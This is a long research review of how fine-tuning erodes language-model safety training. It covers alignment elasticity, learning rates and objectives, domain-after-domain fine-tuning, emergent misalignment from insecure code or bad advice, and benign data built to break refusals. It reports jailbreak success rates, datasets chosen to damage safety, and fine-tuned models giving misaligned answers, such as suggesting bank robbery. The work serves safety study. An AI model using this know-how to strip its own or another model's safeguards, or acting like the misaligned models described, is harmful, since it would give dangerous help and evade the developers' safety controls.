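*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect even a little fine-tuning to erode safety. A model learns its general behaviour from an enormous dataset and its safety behaviour from a small one. The paper argues that further training tends to undo what the model learned from the small dataset and preserve what it learned from the large one, which it calls elasticity.

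Their derivation treats prediction as compression. A model that gives a token probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, which is the token's share of the training loss in different units. Better prediction therefore means a shorter code. They then model training as the joint compression of three datasets: D₁ for pre-training, D₂ for alignment and D₃ for later fine-tuning. The possible answers form the branches of a tree, which they cut off at a fixed depth because a finite model can't represent all of it. The probability of a branch in the combined data is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

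$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

To get a result from this, they assume that the branch probabilities in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are large and most are small, and that the datasets are independent of each other. They then calculate how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂ as D₃ grows, while D₃ remains much smaller than D₂ and D₂ much smaller than D₁. Writing γ₁ and γ₂ for the normalised compression rates, they obtain

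$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant", so the effect on the alignment data is about k times the effect on the pre-training data. If the 110,000 safety examples in Olmo 3's instruction tuning averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 55 million tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in pre-training, and k would be about 107,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

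However, the theorem is a poor model of a customer's fine-tuning run. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice the customer's data comes last and the model no longer sees the other two. It also leaves out the learning rate and the content of D₃, apart from assuming that D₃ is unrelated to the other datasets. The definition subtracts code length from a constant, so a higher normalised rate means better compression, but the accompanying text treats a higher rate as worse. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that adding fine-tuning data improves the model's predictions of the alignment data.

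The experiments test two consequences of elasticity. The first is resistance, the idea that moving a model away from its pre-trained behaviour is harder than moving it back. Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They then trained later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier text gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the gap may instead be due to earlier checkpoints writing more predictable answers.

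The second consequence is rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. The team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first but deteriorated faster, before levelling off. The team found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in models with more pre-training. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed the effect on the film reviews.

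Both experiments used data that directly opposes the earlier training, so neither shows that harmless data causes rebound. A model that learns to give unsafe answers will become less safe, and one that starts out safer has more safety to lose. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses elasticity to explain why alignment is fragile, but the evidence supports elasticity better as an explanation of harmful fine-tuning than as a prediction about fine-tuning on maths problems.

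### Learning rate and batch size

The damage to safety training may depend on the training settings as well as the size of the dataset. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued that poor settings caused much of the reported damage. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, changing the learning rate, batch size and related settings cut harmful compliance, measured by keyword matching, from 15.96% to 4.62%. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of instruction following, stayed about the same.

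Lower learning rates, larger batches and gradient accumulation all helped preserve safety. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it acts much like a larger batch. Kim and colleagues allowed more epochs where learning was slow, but this did not equalise the number of steps. One pass over Dolly's 14,400 examples takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16, while five passes at a batch size of 256 take about 280. Part of the benefit of large batches could therefore come from making fewer updates.

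The learning rate also changed the effect of extra epochs. At 0.00005, harm was high early in training and stayed high. At 0.00002, Kim and colleagues reported that harm fell from 15.56% to 8.56% as training continued, with a similar or better MT-Bench score. This helps explain why Qi and colleagues found no steady rise with more epochs. It also means that the number of epochs is a poor measure of dose unless the learning rate is given too.

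The team's own remedy was to keep a running average of the weights, beginning with the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With m close to 1, the average changes slowly during training and stays nearer the original weights. This reduced harmful compliance to about 3% without any safety examples, which fits the idea that how far the weights move matters more than how much data is used.

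Lowering the learning rate only partly solves the problem. *DataRx* (2026) tested fine-tuning for specific tasks and found that a Mistral model, which started with weaker safety training than the others, still lost substantial safety at a rate of 0.00002. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the tasks, so a customer whose task needs a high rate would lose some accuracy in exchange for the extra safety. MT-Bench can't reveal that loss because it doesn't measure how well the model learned the customer's task. *DataRx* also suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used conservative learning rates on models that were unusually safe to begin with.

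### The training objective

Two runs with the same data and learning rate can still differ in what they train the model to do. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives at budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens:

- supervised fine-tuning, which makes the customer's answers more probable
- DPO, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a control marker to the prompt
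- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half the prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term
- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises a large KL divergence from the original model

They used LoRA with a batch size of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00002. If a GSM8K problem and its solution take about 150 tokens, the token budgets equal roughly 170 to 5,300 problems, or 80 to 2,700 steps. They tested safety by putting harmful requests into five jailbreak prompts, so the results describe resistance to jailbreaks, which may not change in the same way as refusals of plain requests.

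Llama-3.1-8B had similar attack success rates under all six training objectives when fine-tuned on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but the rates diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Under a jailbreak that tells the model to act as a persona without rules, models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO became vulnerable fastest, and those trained with ORPO slowest. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the maths problems, while the one trained with inoculation prompting had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Results from five models clustered by model family at 25,000 tokens, but had begun to cluster by objective by 400,000 tokens.

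Averaged across all budgets and all five jailbreaks on GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate, at 6.8%, followed by supervised fine-tuning at 8.5%. Inoculation prompting averaged 10.1%, and KL regularisation had the highest average, at 11.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that supervised fine-tuning generally does the most damage, unless the other jailbreaks behaved differently from the persona prompt. On the legal data, all six averages fell between 11.8% and 12.3%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points.

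ORPO's advantage may also come from its training data. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave ORPO and DPO unsafe answers as examples to reject, so those models received safety information that the supervised model did not. The KL results are also difficult to interpret, because the formula in the paper subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward moving away from the original model. This is probably a misprint. Despite these problems, the study gives a reason to be cautious about small tests, since two recipes that look equally safe after 200 examples may not remain so after 5,000.

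Other training objectives may have different effects. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* concluded that a model keeps its safety guardrails under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an objective check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem.

### Fine-tuning on one domain after another

Companies sometimes adapt the same model repeatedly, so small losses in safety could add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on medical, legal, coding, financial and scientific data in turn. For each domain, they used LoRA to train on 5,000 examples for three epochs, or about 940 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. Their safety score, out of 100, averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, truthfulness on one test and lack of social bias on another.

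| After training on | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with 10% safety data | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor, the team's own method, estimates which directions in the adapter's weights matter most for safety and restricts updates along them. It also checks the model after training on each domain, and retrains it on safety data if safety has fallen too far. Mixing in safety data was simpler and slowed the decline in safety, but did not stop it.

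With ordinary LoRA, the safety score fell by between 13 and 18 points in each of the first three domains and by less in the last two, when it was already low. General knowledge barely changed over the first three domains, from 46.1 to 44.8 on a standard exam, so the model had not lost its abilities in general. The order of those three domains made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six possible orders. A Mistral model's safety score also fell, from 88.7 to 39.2.

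This is the clearest evidence that losses accumulate, but it doesn't show that changing domains causes them. Guo, Wu and Yiu didn't test a model trained on 25,000 medical examples, or one trained on the same 5,000 examples for 15 epochs. The decline could therefore come from the variety of the data or from training for nearly 4,700 steps at a high learning rate. The composite score also doesn't show how much of the decline comes from fewer refusals. The paper gives 91.4 as the average of the three measures, but also as the refusal rate alone when it sets the threshold for its safety check.

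### Varying the number of examples directly

Very few studies have done anything like the obvious experiment, which is to fine-tune the same model on random samples of different sizes from one ordinary dataset and plot the loss of safety against sample size.

Kim and colleagues compared only two sample sizes. They trained Llama 2 on 15,000 and 50,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of instructions, and also on two other collections, Dolly and Alpaca.

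| Data | Examples | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA, smaller sample | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 |
| ORCA, larger sample | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

The percentages match a test of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, so 0.19% would be a single answer. More than tripling the amount of ORCA data therefore had no detectable effect. Fine-tuning on Dolly, with slightly fewer examples than the smaller ORCA sample, led to harmful answers to about one request in six.

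*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) tests more closely spaced dataset sizes, but with examples selected from Dolly because they were likely to damage safety. Harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then declined as the set grew, probably because a larger selection has to include less damaging examples. Quantity and content changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of quantity.

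Studies that hold the amount of data fixed find that its content can make a very large difference to harmful compliance. In one comparison in *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on the 1,000 benign examples ranked most damaging led to 88.0% harmful compliance, compared with 8.5% for the 1,000 ranked least damaging.

### What volume alone predicts

Four of the runs above used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, so their amounts of fine-tuning can be compared. Their safety measures differ, so only large gaps between the results are meaningful.

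| Data | Distinct examples | Update steps | Weights trained | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | About 50,000 | About 390 | All | Worst-rated answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Cleaned Alpaca | 4,750 | About 1,780 | LoRA, rank 4 | 0.53% harmful answers afterwards |
| Medicine | 5,000 | About 940 | LoRA, rank 16 | Safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 |
| Five domains in turn | 25,000 | About 4,700 | LoRA, rank 16 | Safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9 |

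The runs with more examples or more update steps were not consistently the more damaging ones. The cleaned Alpaca run took nearly twice as many steps as the medical run, on about the same number of examples, yet the resulting model gave almost no harmful answers. Within a single series, more training can do more harm, as it did with the successive domains. But the effect depends on the learning rate, the objective and the data, and with further epochs the harm can level off or fall.

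The learning rate is a better guide to the loss of safety than the number of examples, because it affects how far the weights move, but it can't explain the difference between ORCA and Dolly. A provider who knew only that a customer had uploaded 15,000 harmless instructions for Llama 2 could expect anything from no measurable loss of safety to harmful answers to one in six harmful requests.

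## What counts as benign data, and which of its features matter

Training on Dolly weakened Llama 2's refusals, while training on ORCA left them intact. Neither the number of examples nor the number of update steps explains this difference, but the content of the examples may. Both datasets count as benign, but researchers use that word in three senses, and a dataset can be benign in one sense and not in another.

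Here, "benign data" means data with harmless content, where neither the request nor the answer is harmful. Content is separate from intent, which is harmless if the customer is not trying to weaken the model's safety, and from effect, which is harmless if the model refuses harmful requests as reliably after training as before. A firm that uploads thousands of abusive messages to teach a model to recognise them has harmless intent but harmful content. The "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations are the opposite case, with harmless content that Qi and colleagues wrote to break the model's safety. A provider can check content with a filter but can only guess at intent, and nobody knows the effect until the model has been trained and tested.

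### Alpaca, school maths and one-letter answers

Even ordinary instruction data may not be entirely harmless. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, ran the classifier Llama Guard on examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca, and it flagged 0.6% of them. At that rate, 50,000 examples would include about 300 flagged ones. If those were openly harmful, they could matter a great deal, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples alone was enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

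However, most flagged examples are probably not harmful. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) examined two instruction collections and found that flags were rare and mostly over-cautious. For example, Llama Guard classed a request for help with programming a casino game as non-violent crime. Data with no flagged examples can still do damage. Wang, Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier team had picked because they resembled harmful data. Llama Guard flagged none of them, yet the model's harmfulness score on AdvBench was 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary cleaned Alpaca.

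The share of flagged examples also depends on the filter. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three classifiers on the same set of therapy dialogues. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which the other two lack. A clinic's data could therefore pass one provider's content check and fail another's.

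School maths problems are clearly harmless in content, and training on them often does little to weaken safety. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, only 3% of its replies to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase. But maths data isn't safe in general, since maths problems and lists are common among the examples that researchers select for the damage they do to safety training.

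One-letter answers are also harmless in content, but the effect of training on them is harder to judge. A model that answers a harmful request with "B" gives no help, although some judges misread the reply as harmful. A one-word reply may give some. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* includes replies from a Llama 2 model trained on one-token answers, which responded to harmful requests with single words such as "torrent". The model has stopped refusing, and the word may point the user in the right direction, but it is much less help than a set of instructions.

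### Insecure code and bad medical advice

Some answers are harmful without looking harmful. Insecure code exposes whoever runs it to attack, and wrong medical advice can injure whoever follows it. Such data is not benign in content, even when the request is innocent. Filters can miss it because they mostly sort text by topic, and an answer with the wrong dose looks much like one with the right dose. Catching it would require checking whether the answer is correct.

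Training on this kind of data can cause emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning and is not just a loss of ability. Both the requests and the harmful content of the answers must be outside the training topic, so a model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify.

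Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

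Here the model gives a harmful answer to an innocent question, whereas in alignment erosion it stops refusing harmful requests. The OpenAI team found similarly high misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, so a loss of refusals can't be the whole cause. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets. On their scale, where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Average refusal rates moved by no more than 6.3 percentage points in any model.

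Comparisons with correct data show that misalignment depends on the answers, not on the subject or the amount of training. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same requests with good answers, and these copies showed almost no misalignment. The OpenAI team likewise found none after training on correct advice. The request can also matter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, insecure code did not cause misalignment when the request presented it as teaching material.

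Misalignment requires a fairly large share of bad data, at least in GPT-4o. With the dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but code required 75%. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for filters because subtle errors are harder to catch. Many open models seem resistant. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12. It also found that models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the problem.

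These experiments are evidence about undetected harmful data, so counting them as evidence that harmless data weakens safety would exaggerate the risk of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Good answers in the wrong context

An answer can also be correct and appropriate in its context and still teach the model something harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 examples at a time. In one set, the answers recommended choosing animals by sex, which is normal in livestock breeding. After training on this set, the models gave misaligned answers to between 29% and 51% of questions about equal treatment of men and women, up from at most 3.4%. Training on advice to share research data raised the rate of misaligned answers about users' private data from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%.

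A general safety test would not have detected this privacy problem, because the same models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of the questions researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help with the problem, but 50 good examples about users' privacy brought the rate back to normal.

A language model wrote these training sets and test questions that closely resembled them, so the rates overstate what a customer should expect. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Bakman and colleagues also trained models on 391 real examples from Dolly in which the task is to choose among several options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. These models showed more bias when choosing between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. The test measured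 bias, not refusals, but it shows that a harmless pattern in ordinary data can carry over to a setting where it does harm.

### Linguistic features and later vulnerability

If content matters, measurable features of a text might predict the damage. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in *Accidental Vulnerability*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Habibe and Jin (2025) briefly summarize the project under its earlier title, *Accidental Misalignment*. They state strongly that structural and linguistic patterns in seemingly benign datasets make models more vulnerable.

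The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on six datasets, four ordinary and two openly harmful, using LoRA and stopping each run when the loss reached 1.3. The team then sent the models harmful requests, both without a jailbreak and with three automated jailbreak methods, which search for text that gets a model to comply. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Training data | Examples | Jailbreaks, average | Plain HarmBench requests |
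|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8 | 17.00 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 20.4 | 17.50 |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0 | 17.00 |
| Law | 500 | 21.7 | 17.50 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7 | 17.75 |
| Harmful set 1 | 4,948 | 42.5 | 57.00 |
| Harmful set 2 | 4,994 | 61.7 | 62.25 |

The ordinary datasets had very little effect. On the jailbreak test, the largest increase for any one method was five percentage points, or four of the 80 requests. After fine-tuning on the legal data, the model complied with three more copyright requests (such as requests for song lyrics), two more requests for manipulative text and one fewer about cybercrime. On the 400 plain requests, the largest increase was three requests.

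The team then calculated 13 features for each dataset and measured each feature's rank correlation with the success of the attacks. A rank correlation of 1 means the datasets rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the order is reversed. Attacks succeeded more often when the training answers were longer (0.71), when the prompts or answers were more toxic (0.71 and 0.70), and when the prompts used more varied words (0.61). They succeeded less often when the prompts were more positive in tone (−0.66) or the answers used more varied words (−0.71).

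All six correlations have p-values below 0.01, but those values are consistent with a sample size of 18 (six datasets times three attacks). Three attacks on the same model are not independent tests of its training data. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.71 would have a p-value of about 0.11, before correcting for the 13 features tried.

The harmful datasets also account for most of the pattern. Their answers averaged 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 56 for Alpaca, and their prompts were about 20 times as toxic. Any feature that separates them from the rest will correlate with vulnerability, whether or not it causes it. Word variety also depends on length, because longer texts repeat more words. Among three of the ordinary datasets, the relationship with length reverses. The legal data had the shortest answers and the highest attack rate, while the engineering data had the longest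 answers and the lowest rate. Those differences come from a handful of requests, so they don't establish that shorter answers are riskier.

Pandey and colleagues go further and make a causal claim based on mediation analysis, which splits a feature's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate change, here drift in the model's activations. They estimated that 93% of the effect of prompt toxicity passed through drift. The method assumes that nothing else both varies with the feature and affects the outcome, but these datasets also differ in subject, size and harmfulness. A causal test would vary one feature and hold the rest constant, for example by training on long and short answers to the same questions. The study gives good evidence that harmful data weakens safety, but very little evidence that answer length or vocabulary does.

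### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Features of the text may not determine which harmless examples weaken safety training, because the same example can teach different things to different models. In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed that the important property is how the model must change to fit the example. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to answer requests it refuses. Safety-trained models also refuse some harmless requests by mistake, and if a customer's file pairs such a request with a proper answer, training also replaces a refusal with an answer. The model may learn only to answer that kind of request, or it may become less likely to refuse any request, including harmful ones.

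They tested this with a set of harmless requests that the original model often refused, each with an ordinary, helpful answer. Llama Guard flagged 0.0% of the examples. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the requests before training and 1.9% after 300 steps. Its harmfulness score on AdvBench was then 2.82, compared with 1.13 after the same training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The three datasets ranked in the same order on a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model.

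The best evidence comes from an experiment with four versions of the same 100 requests, each version paired with the same answers. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After identical training, the harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The number of examples and training steps was the same each time, so volume can't explain the increase. The experiment used only one random seed, though.

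A high initial refusal rate does not by itself mean that a dataset will weaken safety training. The model at first refused 94% of the requests in one other training set and 91% in another, but after fine-tuning it complied with 5% of harmful requests in the first case and 69% in the second. The team thinks the first set let the model learn to ignore a superficial cue without changing how it treated other requests. They cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary dataset allows such a shortcut.

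To find out how much of this data it takes, they mixed it with ordinary Alpaca examples, keeping the total at 1,000. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B after 1,000 steps.

| Share of initially refused type | Harmful compliance | Harmfulness score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
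| All | 94% | 2.47 |

Most of the increase occurs above a share of 70%. The compliance figures rely on keyword matching and overstate the harm. The average score is 2.47, so at most 37% of the answers can have received the top rating of 5.

Adding other kinds of data protected the model less than this curve would suggest. When the team kept all 1,000 special examples and added up to 2,000 maths problems or dialogue summaries, compliance stayed at 79% or higher in every mixture except the one with 2,000 maths problems, where it fell to 56%. When the special examples made up half the data, compliance was 15% if the rest was Alpaca but 81% if it was maths. The Alpaca mixture contained 500 special examples and the maths mixture 1,000, so their number may matter more than their share. Alternatively, general instructions may counteract them better than maths does.

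An important control also failed. If the change from refusing to answering weakens safety training, training on the same requests with refusals as the answers should not weaken it. Both models trained this way refused every harmful request, but one also refused every harmless request and the other refused two thirds of them. Their safety scores are therefore little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

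### How often customers would upload such data

Researchers built this dataset to weaken a model's safety training. It shows that data with harmless content can do serious damage, but not that customers' data usually does. How often it does depends on how many harmless requests it contains that the model would have refused before fine-tuning.

Wang, Hu and colleagues report that the original Llama-3.1-8B refused six of 200 ordinary Alpaca instructions (3.0%). This rate may be too high, since keyword matching can count a reply such as "I cannot access the internet" as a refusal. Ordinary Alpaca data is therefore at the bottom of the curve, where the hypothesis predicts little damage. The hypothesis may not explain the losses that Qi and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca, unless the older Llama 2 refused many more of the same instructions.

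The rate could be much higher for customers whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* mentions a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model because the model refuses too often. Such a customer might upload mainly requests that the model wrongly refuses, with no wish to make it less safe in other ways. The cybersecurity data in Pandey and colleagues' study comes closest to a real example, and fine-tuning on it led the model to comply with only three more of the 400 plain harmful requests. But that dataset had just 476 examples, and the team did not report how many the original model would have refused.

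## Distance from what the model already knows

Companies often fine-tune a model on material it handles badly, so their data may be unlike anything in its training. The model might lose more safety the further this data is from its training data, but that depends on how distance is measured. It could be measured from at least three things: the model's own way of writing, the examples its developers used for safety training, or harmful text. A chemistry teacher's notes on toxic gases, written in the flat style of a chatbot, would be close to all three, while a file of Irish folk songs would probably be far from all of them. The songs are the riskier upload if unfamiliar writing weakens refusals, but the notes are riskier if closeness to safety examples or to harmful text weakens them.

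### Answers the model would have written itself

One way to measure how unfamiliar an answer is to a model is to compute the model's average loss per token on that answer before any fine-tuning. This loss is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity under the original model.

In theory, training a model on answers sampled from itself should hardly change it at first. Training follows the gradient of log p, and the average of that gradient over the model's own answers y is

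$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each answer still pulls the weights in some direction, but on average the pulls cancel. They stop cancelling once the weights have moved, since the stored answers then come from an older version of the model. They also don't cancel if someone keeps only the correct answers.

Fraser and colleagues used this idea to separate the effect of new content from the effect of training itself. They took 14,624 questions from Dolly and the same number from Alpaca, and had Llama-3.2-1B answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers and, separately, on the datasets' original answers, with five random seeds and five epochs each. A run takes about 1,140 update steps at their batch size of 64.

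The model complied with far fewer harmful requests after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than the unmodified model after one epoch and slightly less safe by the end of training. So more than a thousand steps of LoRA training did little damage to its safety when the answers were familiar. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the newness of the content drives the loss of safety.

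The two sets of answers may also have differed in length, format and accuracy, and the team did not measure how unlikely the model was to produce the original answers. The paper describes the model as instruction-tuned but links to the version that Meta released without instruction tuning. If the team used that version, the original answers may have taught it to follow instructions of every kind, including harmful ones, which its own answers could not have done. The rise in compliance would then be partly due to the model's improved ability to follow instructions.

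### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best they found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is a prompt from the new task, p₀ is the original model and p the fine-tuned one. Suppose the original model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and fine-tuning makes them equal. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If fine-tuning changes nothing, it is zero.

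Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier. Researchers trained it to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved and 52% to 55% for measures of change in the activations. When the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least and trained it on those, the network forgot less than under any other method tested.

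For language models, the figure was 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and using software tools, then tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. None of the benchmarks measures refusals, so the result supports a link between KL divergence and forgetting in general, but only suggests a link with safety.

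A provider can compute the average loss per token as soon as the customer uploads a file. It can compute the KL divergence only after training, because the divergence measures the effect of training, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the data.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then averaged the fall in accuracy on all the other tasks, two of which were safety tests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge answers from a larger Llama model, its score on that task rose by 11.1 points and its average on the others fell by 38.5. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced, raised the task score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

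However, the models also forgot a lot when they trained on answers that the original model had generated. They forgot little or nothing when Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch. The forgetting seems to conflict with Fraser and colleagues' result, but Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers and used a learning rate five times as high (0.0001 against 0.00002). Lowering the rate to 0.00001 also reduced forgetting, but the models improved less on the task. The link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in these experiments. Chen and colleagues' average mixes safety with other abilities, so it can't show how much of the forgetting was a loss of refusals.

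Together these results give fairly good evidence that a model keeps more of its earlier behaviour when it trains on text it would have written anyway. Customers rarely want to train on such text, though, because they usually fine-tune a model to get answers it doesn't already give.

### Closeness to the safety examples

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, argued what looks like the opposite, that a model loses more safety when the customer's data resembles the examples used in its safety training. Developers rarely publish those examples, so the team built its own chat models. They trained base models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families on 52,000 instruction-following conversations, mixed with safety examples that paired 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with responses from Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

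To compare the safety examples with a customer's data, they passed both through a chat model that had received no safety training. For each example, they recorded the representation at the last token of the answer, f(z). Each safety example s then got a score, its average cosine similarity to the N examples in the customer's data:

$$\text{sim}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{f(s)\cdot f(z_j)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert\,\lVert f(z_j)\rVert}$$

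Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team ranked the safety examples by this score and trained separate models on the most similar, the least similar and a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every model on the customer's data, which was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI requests that a classifier judged harmful after this fine-tuning. The last column is for models trained on all the safety examples.

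| Model and customer data | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Alpaca | 76.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAMSum | 81.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
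| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 65.7 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAMSum | 64.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 | 52.3 |

In every row of the table, the model trained on the least similar safety examples was safer than the one trained on the most similar. The same was true in all eight comparisons with 1,000 safety examples. This consistency is the best evidence for the claim, because most of the individual gaps are small. The widest gap in the table is 10.3 points.

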